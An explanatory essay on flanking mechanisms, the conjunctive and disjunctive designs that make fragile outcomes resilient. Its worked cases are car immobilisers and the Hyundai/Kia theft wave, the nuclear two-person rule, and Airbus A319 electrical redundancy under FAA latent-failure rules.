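# Flanking mechanisms: how a second mechanism makes a fragile one resilient

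## What a flanking mechanism is, and its two forms

A flanking mechanism is a second mechanism that secures the intended result when the first alone would fail. People add one when they do not want an important outcome to depend on a single device, rule or person.

Some cars start only if the metal key turns the lock and a chip in the key sends the correct code to the car's electronics. A thief with a copy of the metal key still can't start the car without the code.

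An aircraft instrument with a main circuit and a reserve circuit works differently. If a wire in the main circuit breaks, the reserve circuit supplies the current and the pilot can still read the dial.

Without the second mechanism, each of these outcomes would be fragile, meaning it would depend on one mechanism that can easily fail. A copied key would be enough to steal the car, and a broken wire would be enough to disable the instrument. But in the car, both mechanisms must allow something for it to happen, while in the aircraft either one can make it happen.

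### Both or either

The output is the event that an arrangement governs, such as the car being driven off or current reaching the instrument. In a conjunctive design, the output occurs only if both mechanisms let it through. In a disjunctive design, it occurs if either mechanism delivers it. If each mechanism can only pass (let the output through or deliver it) or block (fail to do so), two mechanisms give four cases.

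| First mechanism | Second mechanism | Conjunctive design | Disjunctive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | output occurs | output occurs |
| passes | blocks | no output | output occurs |
| blocks | passes | no output | output occurs |
| blocks | blocks | no output | no output |

The two designs give the same result when the mechanisms agree. They differ only in the middle rows, where one mechanism passes the output and the other blocks it. In those rows, a conjunctive design blocks the output, while a disjunctive design passes it.

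The better form depends on which mistake is the greater concern. A conjunctive design protects against wrongful action, in which the output occurs when it should not, as when a stranger drives the car away. One mechanism that passes by mistake cannot produce the output alone. A disjunctive design protects against wrongful failure, in which the output does not occur when it should, as when the instrument goes dark in flight. One mechanism that blocks by mistake cannot prevent the output alone. Both designs have drawbacks. With the conjunctive design, for example, the car's owner needs two things to work every morning instead of one.

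A car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop it, is a second disjunctive case. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor uses this example in a passage from *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* quoted by the website Farnam Street. If each circuit fails with probability 1/10, independently of the other, both fail together with probability 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. A third independent circuit lowers the probability of total failure to 1/1,000. A common-cause failure, which is one event or shared weakness that disables both mechanisms, breaks the assumption of independence, and multiplying the probabilities then gives a figure that is far too low.

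Engineers would call Bendor's second circuit redundancy, or a backup. *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design*, a 2011 paper on robustness, lists examples from several fields, such as metabolic pathways that can partly stand in for one another, backup devices in engineering, and backup communications in an army. In each case, one component or pathway can take over from another, so losing one need not matter. The paper distinguishes this from resistance, where a designer makes a component tougher instead of backing it up, for instance by using very high-quality parts where nobody could replace a broken one. Resistance makes the first mechanism less likely to fail, while a flanking mechanism takes over when it does.

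"Backup" describes the reserve circuit but not the car's code check. The code check is a further condition for starting the engine, and it helps only when the key lock has opened for the wrong person. If the lock jams, the code check cannot start the engine for the owner. "Flanking mechanism" covers both the circuit and the code check.

### Why the output has to be named first

The same design can be called conjunctive or disjunctive, depending on how the event is described. Suppose a car has two locks, and a thief must open both to drive it away. The design is conjunctive if the event is "the car drives off", because both locks must open. It is disjunctive if the event is "the theft is prevented", because only one lock must hold.

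The switch is an instance of a rule of logic, one of De Morgan's laws. Write K for "the key lock opens" and C for "the code check succeeds". The car can drive off when

K and C.

It stays where it is when that is false, and "not (K and C)" comes to the same thing as

(not K) or (not C).

Denying an "and" statement gives an "or" statement. The car moves only if K and C are both true, so it does not move if K is false or C is false. The thief with the copied key is in the second row of the table, where K is true, C is false, and the car does not move. We can correctly say either that one of the two necessary conditions was missing or that one of the two sufficient obstacles was present.

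The aircraft instrument example reverses in the same way. The instrument has power if either the main circuit or the reserve circuit delivers it, so the design is disjunctive for that output. But if the instrument is smoking and the crew want to cut its power, both circuits must be off. Someone who thought of the design only as disjunctive might pull a single breaker and expect that to be enough.

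So we have to name the output before we can say which form applies. "The car is conjunctive" is incomplete until we add "with respect to being driven off", and then we can check it against the table.

It also helps to define the output as a physical event, such as "the car drives off", rather than as a goal, such as "the theft is prevented". The goal assumes that the driver is a thief. If the owner is at the wheel and the code reader has died, the car also stays put, but no theft has been prevented and the owner has suffered a wrongful failure. The car can drive off or stay put with either person at the wheel, so whether it should have driven off remains a separate question.

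Naming the output also guards against assuming that when there are two mechanisms, one backs up the other. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021), a philosophical paper on social institutions, describes a man who is tempted to cheat but decides against it. The prospect of disapproval may influence him, and so may the thought that cheating is wrong, but Hindriks points out that neither need be enough on its own to explain the decision. If it takes both to hold him back, then the output, "he refrains", occurs only when both motives are present (the conjunctive column), and he will cheat if he loses either one. His honesty is still fragile, and would be less so only if each motive were strong enough to hold him back alone.

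### Working all the time or standing by

"Conjunctive" and "disjunctive" describe what it takes for the output to occur, not whether both mechanisms are always active. A standby mechanism, for example, acts only when the first fails or drifts.

Both conjunctive and disjunctive designs can be always active or on standby. The car's design is conjunctive, and both its checks run at every start. A bank that asks for a second password only when a payment looks odd also has a conjunctive design, at least for those payments, but its second check is usually inactive. Two brake circuits that both act whenever the driver presses the pedal are disjunctive and always active, while a reserve circuit that switches on only after the main one fails is a disjunctive standby.

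The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, illustrates the standby case with a ball that rolls along a straight line between small posts on either side. The posts can damp a force that would push the ball off course. They can also return the ball to its line if the force still has some effect or if the ball simply wanders. As long as nothing disturbs the ball, the posts do nothing. The ball's own motion carries it forward, and a full account of the forces that acted on it would not mention the posts.

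If the output is "the ball keeps to its line", this is a disjunctive design with a standby mechanism, because either undisturbed motion or correction by the posts can produce the output. Pettit uses the picture to explain how self-interest can back up habits that people follow without thinking of their own advantage. He calls this virtual control, meaning control by a factor that does nothing while all goes well but would correct a departure. Hindriks collects Pettit's other images for it, including a heating system that runs only when a room's temperature strays well away from its target, and a co-pilot who is ready to take over.

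The definition of a standby mechanism mentions both failure and drift because the reserve circuit and the posts do different jobs. The reserve circuit replaces something that has stopped. The posts correct the ball's path when it drifts but leave its own motion to carry it, much as heating returns a room to its target temperature and then shuts off.

Unlike an always-active mechanism, a standby mechanism needs something to start it at the right moment. The posts need no extra equipment for this, because the straying ball runs into them. A heating system needs a thermostat, which can break. The failure of a standby mechanism can also be harder to notice. A driver whose code reader has stopped working finds out the next time they try to start the car, but a dead reserve circuit can go undetected for as long as the main circuit works, unless somebody tests it.

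### Lasting is not the same as being resilient

If two of these balls, one with posts and one without, roll perfectly straight for an hour because nothing disturbs them, their records will be identical. A gust of wind would show the difference between them.

An outcome is resilient, in the sense that matters for flanking mechanisms, if it would persist across a range of possible disturbances. Pettit distinguishes this persistence across contingencies from persistence over time, since a pattern can last a long time with very little resilience. He separates three things that a social scientist might want to explain about a pattern of behaviour: why it emerged, why it has continued, and why it is resilient. The posts explain only the third. They had no part in starting the ball or keeping it going, but they explain why it would still roll straight if a breeze blew.

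Engineers find the same gap in systems with good records. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that highly reliable systems may be brittle when they meet a disturbance nobody modelled. Citing Marais and colleagues (2004), the paper reports that the Space Shuttle's design had more than 3,000 single points of failure, and it attributes them to the pursuit of reliability itself. A single point of failure is a part whose loss is enough to bring down the system, because no second mechanism flanks it. A long run of successes may show that each such part is excellent, but it does not show what would happen if one broke.

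*Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) proposes a better test for what it calls robustness, which is to subject two systems that perform equally well to the same unexpected event and see which performs better afterwards. The paper treats robustness and resiliency as related but distinct properties, whereas Pettit uses "robust" and "resilient" almost interchangeably, and his posts both absorb a disturbance and undo its effects. In the broad sense, "resilience" covers both an outcome that holds firm and one that a mechanism promptly restores.

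Resilience is always resilience to a particular disturbance, so a claim that an outcome is resilient should name the disturbance. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling social resilience*, observe that the same system can withstand an earthquake yet succumb to the spread of a disease. The reserve circuit makes the instrument resilient to a broken wire in the main circuit, but not to the instrument itself burning out. This resilience comes from the relation between the two circuits, since the reserve circuit alone is only a wire and a source of current. Bellanca (2026), in *Institutional Failure Modes*, similarly argues that the durability of institutions is not a property of individual mechanisms, and rejects theories that explain their persistence by one mechanism such as legitimacy or aligned incentives.

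According to Schweitzer and colleagues, resilience can be recognised only in the presence of shocks. Pettit thinks it can also be recognised in advance. One may find by experience that the ball keeps to its line, without understanding why, or one may notice the posts and work out that they would keep it there. Pettit's position seems more plausible, though working out what a mechanism would do is more prone to error than watching it do it. The disagreement hardly matters in practice for an aircraft instrument, since an engineer can switch off the main circuit on the ground and see whether the needle moves. A social custom often can't be tested this way, so the case for its resilience has to depend much more on an account of the mechanism that would preserve it.

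## Conjunctive designs: the car lock and the two-person rule

A modern car has a conjunctive design with more than two parts if the output is "the car drives off". To drive it away, a person has to get past the door lock to get in, the steering lock to turn the wheel and the electronic immobiliser to start the engine. How much each mechanism adds depends on whether it checks anything that the others don't.

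### What each lock checks

A car's door lock opens with a key of the right shape or, on most recent cars, a radio fob. *AutoGuardX* (2025), a paper on the security of connected vehicles, describes a keyed tumbler mechanism that is simple and cheap but vulnerable to force. A thief can get in without the key or fob by breaking a window.

The steering lock is a bolt that holds the steering column still until the driver turns the key in the ignition. It works however the person entered the car, so it can stop a thief who got past the door lock. But the same key usually opens both locks, so the steering lock adds no protection against a thief with a copied key.

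The immobiliser checks an electronic code. *Engine Immobilisers*, by Potter and Thomas, describes a device that isolates the ignition system, the fuel system, the starter or some combination of them. In a car without one, turning the key completes a circuit between the battery and the starter, as Jalopnik's *Are Immobilizers Effective At Preventing Car Thefts?* explains. With an immobiliser, the car must also recognise a transponder, a small radio chip usually inside the key. An early version, on the 1986 Chevrolet Corvette, used a resistor in the key, and the engine started only if the current through it was at the correct level.

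The owner hardly notices this extra check because the metal blade and the chip are in the same key, but a thief often has to steal that key.

The extra check can fail wrongfully and shut out the owner. The chip in a traditional key draws its power from the car, but a keyless fob needs a battery to answer the car's radio signal. If the battery is flat, the car detects no valid key, so the doors stay locked and the engine won't start, as they would for a stranger.

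Manufacturers usually provide a way round a dead fob battery, with a metal blade hidden in the fob and a place near the driver's seat where the car can read the chip at close range without battery power. The close-range reader creates a small disjunctive design inside the larger conjunctive one, because the code check can succeed through either the radio signal or the close-range reading. A spare key at home gives the owner similar protection, although it's also one more key that someone could steal.

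### The Dutch evidence

The effect of immobilisers on car theft is hard to measure. Jalopnik cites research that attributes an 80% fall in the US car theft rate between 1990 and 2020 to immobilisers, but many other things changed over that period, and only about a third of the cars on American roads had one in 2010. Comparing new cars with old ones at a single date is no more reliable, because a car's age affects its risk of theft with or without an immobiliser.

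The European Union required an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998. Manufacturers added the device to different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, which made a better comparison possible. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, used these differences in timing to estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who turned to cars without it. Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a total of 1,700 euros.

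Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) set out the method in detail in an earlier version, *The Engine Immobilizer*. For each of 24 car models and each year of manufacture, they calculated the share of cars on Dutch roads that were stolen in each year from 1995 to 2008. They then compared cars made before and after the immobiliser became standard in each model, controlling for model, age, year of manufacture and the general level of theft in each year. They left out models that had a major redesign when the immobiliser was introduced, because the redesign itself might have changed the theft rate.

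Some of the gap in theft between cars with and without the device arose because thieves moved to older cars. The 2013 version estimates that this displacement raised theft of older cars by 26%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size. Displacement accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest is the net fall in theft, which the 2013 version puts at 46%.

Both percentages need a correction. The regression measures changes in the natural logarithm of the theft rate, and the 2013 version reads these changes directly as percentages, which is accurate only when they are small. A change of −0.46 in the logarithm means a fall of

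1 − e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.37,

or 37%, and a change of 0.26 means a rise of about 30%. The published figure of 40% is therefore more credible than the 46% in the working paper. It would take a much larger error to overturn the case for the device, because the 2013 version cites a social cost of about 6,600 euros for an average vehicle theft, nearly four times the cost of preventing one.

After the same conversion, the estimated fall in theft was about half for the two cheapest classes of car but only about 15% for executive cars, and the latter estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Yet executive cars had been about four times as likely to be stolen as small city cars. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders gave up more easily than professionals, who could still pass both checks at once by stealing the key.

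The comparison supports a causal claim better than a national trend does, but it depends on no other security feature having spread as suddenly in the same few years. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that central locking and alarms spread much more slowly in Britain, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. Their evidence on displacement to other crimes is thinner, mainly that motorcycle theft was also falling. They also warn that the effect may depend on immobilisers being compulsory, because where they are optional, thieves can still find new cars without them.

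### Hyundai and Kia: a key without a code

The United States has no national requirement for immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them. Among 2015 models, self-arming immobilisers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' vehicle lines but on only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit that analyses American insurance claims.

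For years this seemed to make little difference. In 2019 theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were close to the national average of fewer than three a year per 1,000 insured vehicles. The rate began to climb in mid-2020 and at times exceeded 37 per 1,000 for the cars most at risk. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021) estimated that theft claims for the two makes in Wisconsin were more than 30 times as frequent in 2021 as in 2019.

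Like the ball without posts, these cars had a good record only until thieves learned how vulnerable they were. The institute partly blames instructional videos on social media. But *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026), a study of one city's records, dates the start of the rise to 2020 and cites research in Los Angeles that found thefts rising before the social media trend was widely known. The videos probably accelerated a rise that had already begun.

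In the same city, 94% of the Hyundais and Kias stolen in 2021 and 2022 were from model years 2011 to 2021, when most of these models lacked a standard immobiliser. In 2019, the share was 80.5%. Part of the increase could reflect newer cars joining the fleet, so the percentages alone don't prove that thieves were selecting cars without immobilisers, but together with the contrast between manufacturers they make it very likely. The contrast doesn't show how much an immobiliser reduces theft in general, because thieves went looking for these makes once they were notorious.

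In February 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update that lets the engine start only if a key is in the ignition. Jalopnik calls this "essentially equipping vehicles with immobilizer technology", but the new check is active only if the driver locks the doors with the fob. If the driver locks them another way, perhaps because the fob's battery is flat, the car is as easy to start as before. With a keyless immobiliser, a flat battery shuts out the owner rather than helping a thief.

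The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars that had not received the update, using claims from 2023 and 2024.

| Type of claim | Updated cars compared with others |
|---|---|
| All theft claims | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole vehicle | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 50% higher |

Vandalism may have risen because thieves who don't know about the update damage the car before finding that it won't start. The conjunctive design has worked in these cases, but the owner still has a repair bill. The update includes a window sticker to warn thieves off before they try.

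An earlier estimate was more favourable. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the data institute's sister organisation, reported 53% fewer theft claims and 64% fewer whole-vehicle thefts. The update didn't necessarily become less effective after that. Thefts of cars without it also fell in 2024, which narrowed the gap between the two groups, and the institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in both makes.

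This comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because owners chose whether to get the update. Careful owners may have been more likely to get it and also more likely to park somewhere safe, which would make the update look too effective. Owners who felt most at risk may also have been quicker to get it, which would make it look less effective. The institute adjusted for factors including the model, the state, the density of vehicles and the driver's age, but it could not adjust for how careful the owner was. The comparison also cannot separate prevention from displacement. If thieves left an updated car and took the one next to it, the gap in theft rates between updated and other cars would widen without any fall in total theft.

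By December 2024, only about 40% of eligible cars had the update. Claims for the eligible cars had fallen by roughly 70% from their peak in mid-2023 but were still at 10 or 11 per 1,000. According to National Insurance Crime Bureau figures reported by Insurance Journal (2026), the two makes accounted for 14% of all US vehicle thefts in 2025, down from 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2023. The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model, with 21,732 thefts. These shares show the direction of the trend, but they reflect both the update and everything else that changed, including how often thieves stole other makes.

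The companies have since agreed to fit reinforced protectors around the ignition cylinders of about seven million cars, according to the motoring website GearCrushers, and to put immobilisers in all future models sold in the US. The protector is a form of resistance, whereas the immobiliser is a flanking mechanism.

Older cars will remain on the road for a long time. SlashGear's *Researchers Say 'Kia Boys' Crime Spree Could Last Into The 2040s* reports a forecast that thefts of the affected Hyundai Sonatas in Los Angeles will not fall below 10 a year until 2042. Walford (2026), in *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys*, forecasts that thefts of the vulnerable models as a whole will become negligible between 2043 and 2050. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but it rests partly on what happened to older Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys, which thieves kept targeting for years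 after newer versions had immobilisers.

### Two people and one weapon

The two-person rule applies a conjunctive design to people. In the US armed forces, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Without that knowledge, the second person might be able to describe sabotage afterwards but couldn't recognise it in time to stop it.

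A similar rule applies to launching. Two officers staff each underground control centre for the Minuteman, the American land-based long-range missile. When a launch order arrives, both check that it is authentic and then must turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. If the output is "the crew sends the launch command", it requires both officers, so either can prevent it by leaving a key unturned.

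A car key combines the metal blade and the chip so that the owner can drive alone, while the launch centre divides its keys between two people so that neither can launch alone. The two officers' authority must also be separate. If the senior officer could order the junior one to turn a key, one person's decision would be enough to launch, however far apart the switches were.

Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. This extends the separation, because the people who hold the code are normally not the people who guard the weapon.

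These arrangements constrain the people who carry out an order, not the person who gives it. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The officers confirm that an order is genuine, but the two-person rule doesn't require them to judge whether it is wise.

### "Always" and "never"

Each key, code or officer added to prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon could also block authorised use. This matters because a government that relies on nuclear weapons for deterrence needs its adversaries to believe that they would work. Weapon designers therefore speak of an "always/never" requirement: the weapon must always work when someone with the proper authority orders its use, and it must never detonate otherwise, whether through accident or an unauthorised act.

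"Never" requires preventing wrongful action, and "always" requires preventing wrongful failure. Each extra condition makes "never" easier to achieve and "always" harder. A lost code or a sick officer could block a legitimate order as easily as an illegitimate one.

Spare people and parts can ease the conflict, as long as each spare stays within its own role. If many officers are qualified to sit in either seat, an officer who falls ill can be replaced without giving anyone two keys. The arrangement is disjunctive within each role, because any qualified officer will do, but remains conjunctive between the roles, because the launch still takes two officers. Letting one officer hold both keys in an emergency would serve "always", but it would be a mistake, because anyone who could create or fake an emergency could then act alone.

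### When two checks are really two

A conjunctive design gives the intended protection only if each mechanism can block the output by itself. The Hyundai and Kia update meets this condition only when the driver has armed it. A second officer meets it only if that officer can really refuse to turn the key. If the officer's consent is a formality, one person still makes the decision alone.

The mechanisms also need to block on different grounds. The steering lock and the immobiliser do, but the door lock and the steering lock usually don't. The two launch officers only partly meet this requirement. They decide separately, so one officer who wants to launch without orders can't. But they examine the same message, and a forgery good enough to deceive one might well deceive the other.

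Modern American nuclear weapons apply this principle to accidents. Two strong switches separate the power supply from the parts that set off the explosion, and each closes only when it receives its own distinctive signal. One signal represents a human decision to use the weapon, and the other depends on sensors that detect flight conditions, such as the acceleration of a launch. If a fire in a storage building produced the first signal, the second switch would still be open because the sensors would not have detected flight.

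## Disjunctive designs: reserve circuits in aircraft

The two switches in a nuclear weapon block electrical power, whereas an airliner needs power to reach the cockpit instruments even after something has broken. Its designers therefore fit several sources of electricity, any of which can supply the most important equipment. The design is disjunctive if the output is defined as "current reaches the captain's main display".

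### The sources of power

The Airbus A319 airliner normally gets its electricity from two generators, one on each engine. Each generator feeds its own network through a main bus, a conductor that supplies current to many pieces of equipment. The No. 1 generator also powers the essential buses, which supply the most critical equipment (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

The aircraft has three other kinds of electrical power source. The auxiliary power unit (APU) is a small engine with a generator as powerful as either of the main ones. The ram air turbine is a propeller that swings out into the airstream, where the aircraft's speed turns it. The turbine pressurises hydraulic fluid, which drives a small emergency generator. The third source is a set of batteries.

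| Source | Capacity | When it supplies power | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine generators | 90 kVA each | Throughout a normal flight | As long as the engines run |
| APU generator | 90 kVA | After the crew start the APU | As long as there is fuel |
| Emergency generator | 5 kVA | After both main buses lose power | As long as the aircraft flies fast enough |
| Batteries | Small | Until another source takes over | Roughly half an hour |

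The emergency generator can carry only one-eighteenth of the electrical load that a main generator can. That is enough to keep the aircraft flyable but not to run everything on board.

### From two generators to none

Each engine generator has a control unit that monitors its output. If the output goes outside its limits, the control unit opens a switch that disconnects the generator from its network, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2006). Two other switches, which normally keep the networks apart, then close so that the remaining generator can supply both. That generator can power the whole aircraft once the system has automatically disconnected some of the galley equipment.

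The aircraft still has almost everything it needs, but it has lost its margin. The crew can restore that margin by starting the APU, whose generator replaces the lost one. If the second engine generator fails before they do, both main buses lose power and the ram air turbine deploys automatically. The crew can also deploy it by hand. The batteries supply power for the few seconds the turbine needs to start.

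Airbus' safety article *Preventing Loss of Engine Generators on A320 Family, A330 and A340 Aircraft* describes one such event. An A319 was descending through 31,500 feet when its No. 2 generator failed. The other generator failed five seconds later, and the turbine deployed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Of the six cockpit screens, only the captain's two and the upper central one stayed on. The crew restored one generator after 2 minutes and 46 seconds on emergency power, and the other a minute and a half later. They started the APU as a precaution and landed safely.

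The first officer's screens went dark in that event because the emergency generator does not feed them. The emergency generator is therefore a flanking mechanism for the output "current reaches the captain's main display" but not for "current reaches the first officer's main display", which has one fewer reserve than it would if every generator fed it.

### Reserves that run and reserves that wait

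The two engine generators are always active, while the ram air turbine is a standby mechanism that stays folded away until needed. If a running generator fails, the crew usually know at once because its control unit trips and a warning light comes on.

A running reserve wears out along with the mechanism it backs up. Downer points out in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that identical parts running side by side are likely to wear in similar ways and so fail at similar times. An idle reserve avoids most of that wear.

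A reserve that is already running may still need a switch before it can take over. Each engine generator feeds its own network, so when one fails, the other can power its network only if the switches between the two networks close.

Hydraulic systems can sometimes do without this step. Airliners use high-pressure fluid to move the rudder and other control surfaces, and they have separate circuits because a leak can empty a whole circuit. Van Rensselar (2013), in *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, notes that most flight control systems have tandem actuators, in which two pistons fed by different circuits can push on the same surface, so if one circuit loses pressure, the other is already pushing. The F-15 fighter also has valves that detect a fall in pressure and switch control to another of its three systems, and it can land after losing any two.

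In November 2010 a Qantas A380 landed safely at Singapore after fragments from a burst engine disc cut a line and drained one of the aircraft's hydraulic circuits. Separate circuits protect an aircraft only if the damage leaves at least one of them intact, and in a few accidents a single event has cut them all.

### The weak point is often the switch

A simple formula shows how much a reserve is worth when it depends on a switch. Let F1 be the probability that the main source fails during a flight. Let c be the probability that the switch then works, and R2 the probability that the reserve works once it is connected. The reserve saves the supply only if the switch and the reserve both work, which has probability c × R2. The probability of losing the supply is therefore

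F = F1(1 − cR2).

Suppose the main source fails on one flight in 1,000, the switch works 95% of the time and the reserve works 99% of the time. Then

F = 0.001 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00006,

or about 6 losses in 100,000 flights. Without any reserve there would be 100. If the switch were perfect, there would be only 1. But if the reserve were perfect and the switch stayed as it was, there would still be 5. An engineer who spent the whole budget on a better reserve would hardly improve the result.

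The design as a whole is disjunctive, since either the main source or the reserve can supply the instrument. It has a conjunctive part, though, because the reserve can do so only if both it and the switch work.

The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2009* (2009) describes how this weakness caused serious trouble on a flight from Alicante to Bristol in September 2006. The A319 had departed with its No. 1 generator switched off because of a fault on the previous flight, so the APU generator was feeding the left network. In the cruise, an intermittent fault in the No. 1 control unit cut off the left network, and the essential bus lost power too.

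The right network was still live and could have fed the essential bus, but on this aircraft the crew had to switch the bus over to it by hand. They tried, but the switch didn't work, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The captain's screens went blank, the autopilot stopped working and all the radios failed, so the crew couldn't speak to air traffic control for the rest of the flight. The landing gear didn't extend when they selected it down, so they lowered it with the emergency system and landed safely.

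In the formula's terms, R2 was high on that flight but c was zero. According to FlightGlobal, the AAIB recommended an automatic transfer for the essential bus in December 2006, Airbus issued a service bulletin to enable it in 2007, and the final report repeated the recommendation. But an automatic switch needs a reliable way to identify what has gone wrong. The AAIB also recommended changing the control unit's logic, which had treated a fault inside the unit as a fault in the system outside it.

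The switch can have a reserve of its own if either one can act alone. Downer argues that a reserve switch leads to an infinite regress, because something would have to choose between the two switches, and that device could fail as well. This is true when a device has to decide which of two signals to trust, but not for the ram air turbine, which either an automatic or a manual trigger can deploy. If the automatic trigger worked 95% of the time and the crew independently succeeded in 90% of the remaining cases, c would rise to 0.995. In the example above, losses would fall from 6 to about 1.5 in 100,000 flights. The second trigger also makes it more likely that the turbine will deploy when nobody needs it, but this is usually a much smaller problem than having no power.

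### A reserve can be dead for months

The 99% in the example can't stay fixed, because the reserve is more likely to have failed the longer it goes untested. Engineers call a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it happens. Vibration or moisture can damage an idle part, or the part may have been faulty when it was installed. Downer cites the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had one slide that did most of the work and a second in reserve. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised the design because the second slide could fail undetected, leaving the aircraft one failure from disaster for long periods.

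Testing limits how long this can last. Suppose an idle reserve fails at a rate of λ per hour and mechanics test it every T hours, repairing it if it is dead. Just after a test, the probability that it is dead is zero. Just before the next test, the probability is about λT, as long as λT is small. On average it is about half that:

average probability that the reserve is dead ≈ λT/2.

With one failure per 50,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, this gives 1%, the figure in the example. The table shows what happens with other intervals if everything else stays the same. (At 10,000 hours λT is no longer small, so the last row uses the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/λT.)

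| Time between tests | Average chance that the reserve is dead | Losses per 100,000 flights, switch 95% reliable | Losses per 100,000 flights, perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 hours | 9.4% | 13.9 | 9.4 |

Shortening the interval between tests from 10,000 hours to 1,000 prevents more than half the losses, but shortening it further to 100 achieves little unless the switch improves too. Mechanics should therefore test the whole changeover by cutting the main source and checking that the reserve takes over, since a reserve that works on a test bench is no use if the switch can't connect it.

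### What the rules require

The FAA's rules for large aircraft address single failures, combined failures and latent failures separately. Under the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which broadly means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. In the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the rule just by making one part extremely resistant to failure, and has to give the part a flanking mechanism.

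Under the guidance, a set of failures also counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, the FAA treats the loss of two circuits in the same duct as one failure if one fire could burn through both.

Each catastrophic failure condition must also be "extremely improbable", which the guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from a target of less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, each can have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. The number 100 is a rough assumption, so the one-in-a-billion figure is a convention rather than a measured limit of safety.

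The standard applies to the loss of a function, not to each part. Testing couldn't realistically show that a single part meets it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. But a manufacturer can gather evidence that each of two channels fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most one in 10 billion. Downer is mainly concerned that engineers use redundancy this way to claim reliability that no test could show. The FAA partly concedes the point, saying that meeting the number isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

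The 2024 rule was mainly a response to latent failures. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimise how long they can last. This requirement doesn't apply if the system would meet its main safety targets even with the latent failure already present. Under the guidance, automatic monitoring or checks at each power-up are preferable to maintenance at long intervals.

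If two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three things:

- Adding a further layer of protection would be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of the catastrophe is still "remote", meaning about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

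An example in the FAA guidance shows why the last condition matters. A hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. Its probability is therefore

0.000004 × 1,000 = 0.004.

The second failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour, or 2.5 in 10 million over a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying that by 0.004, the probability of the hidden failure, gives one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per hour. This is within the limit of one in a billion per hour, but the pair still fails the rule because 0.004 is four times the limit for hidden failures. Checking every 250 hours instead would bring that probability down to 0.001.

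The limit protects the people on an aircraft whose reserve has failed. The average risk across a fleet can be very low even while a few aircraft fly for months with no reserve. In the FAA's example, an aircraft with the hidden failure faces a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the target. The rule can't remove this extra risk, but it limits its size and the number of aircraft likely to be exposed to it.

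Where safety depends on a periodic check, the manufacturer must now make that check a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance instructions. The European Union's regulator adopted similar criteria in 2020. The American rule covers applications for new type certificates, so it did not require manufacturers to redesign older aircraft such as the A319.

### Spirit Airlines Flight 1818

On 15 February 2020, an A319 with 117 people on board was approaching Sacramento from Las Vegas. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, as the aircraft descended from 4,000 to 2,000 feet, the pilots heard a click behind the captain's seat and saw a warning that the No. 2 generator had failed. About 11 seconds later they heard another click and lost the No. 1 generator too. Both main buses lost power, and several screens and systems stopped working.

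The ram air turbine deployed automatically and began to drive the emergency generator. The crew declared an emergency, asked for an immediate visual approach and landed without further trouble. Nobody was hurt. Without the turbine, the batteries would have been the only source of electrical power until the crew could restart a generator or the APU. The aircraft might still have landed safely on battery power, since it was close to the runway.

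Both generators were still turning when their control units disconnected them because the frequency of the current was outside the allowed limits. Each generator contains a drive that converts the engine's varying speed into a constant one, and the cylinder block in each drive had worn badly. An aftermarket company had reworked both blocks. When investigators replaced the blocks, both generators passed their tests.

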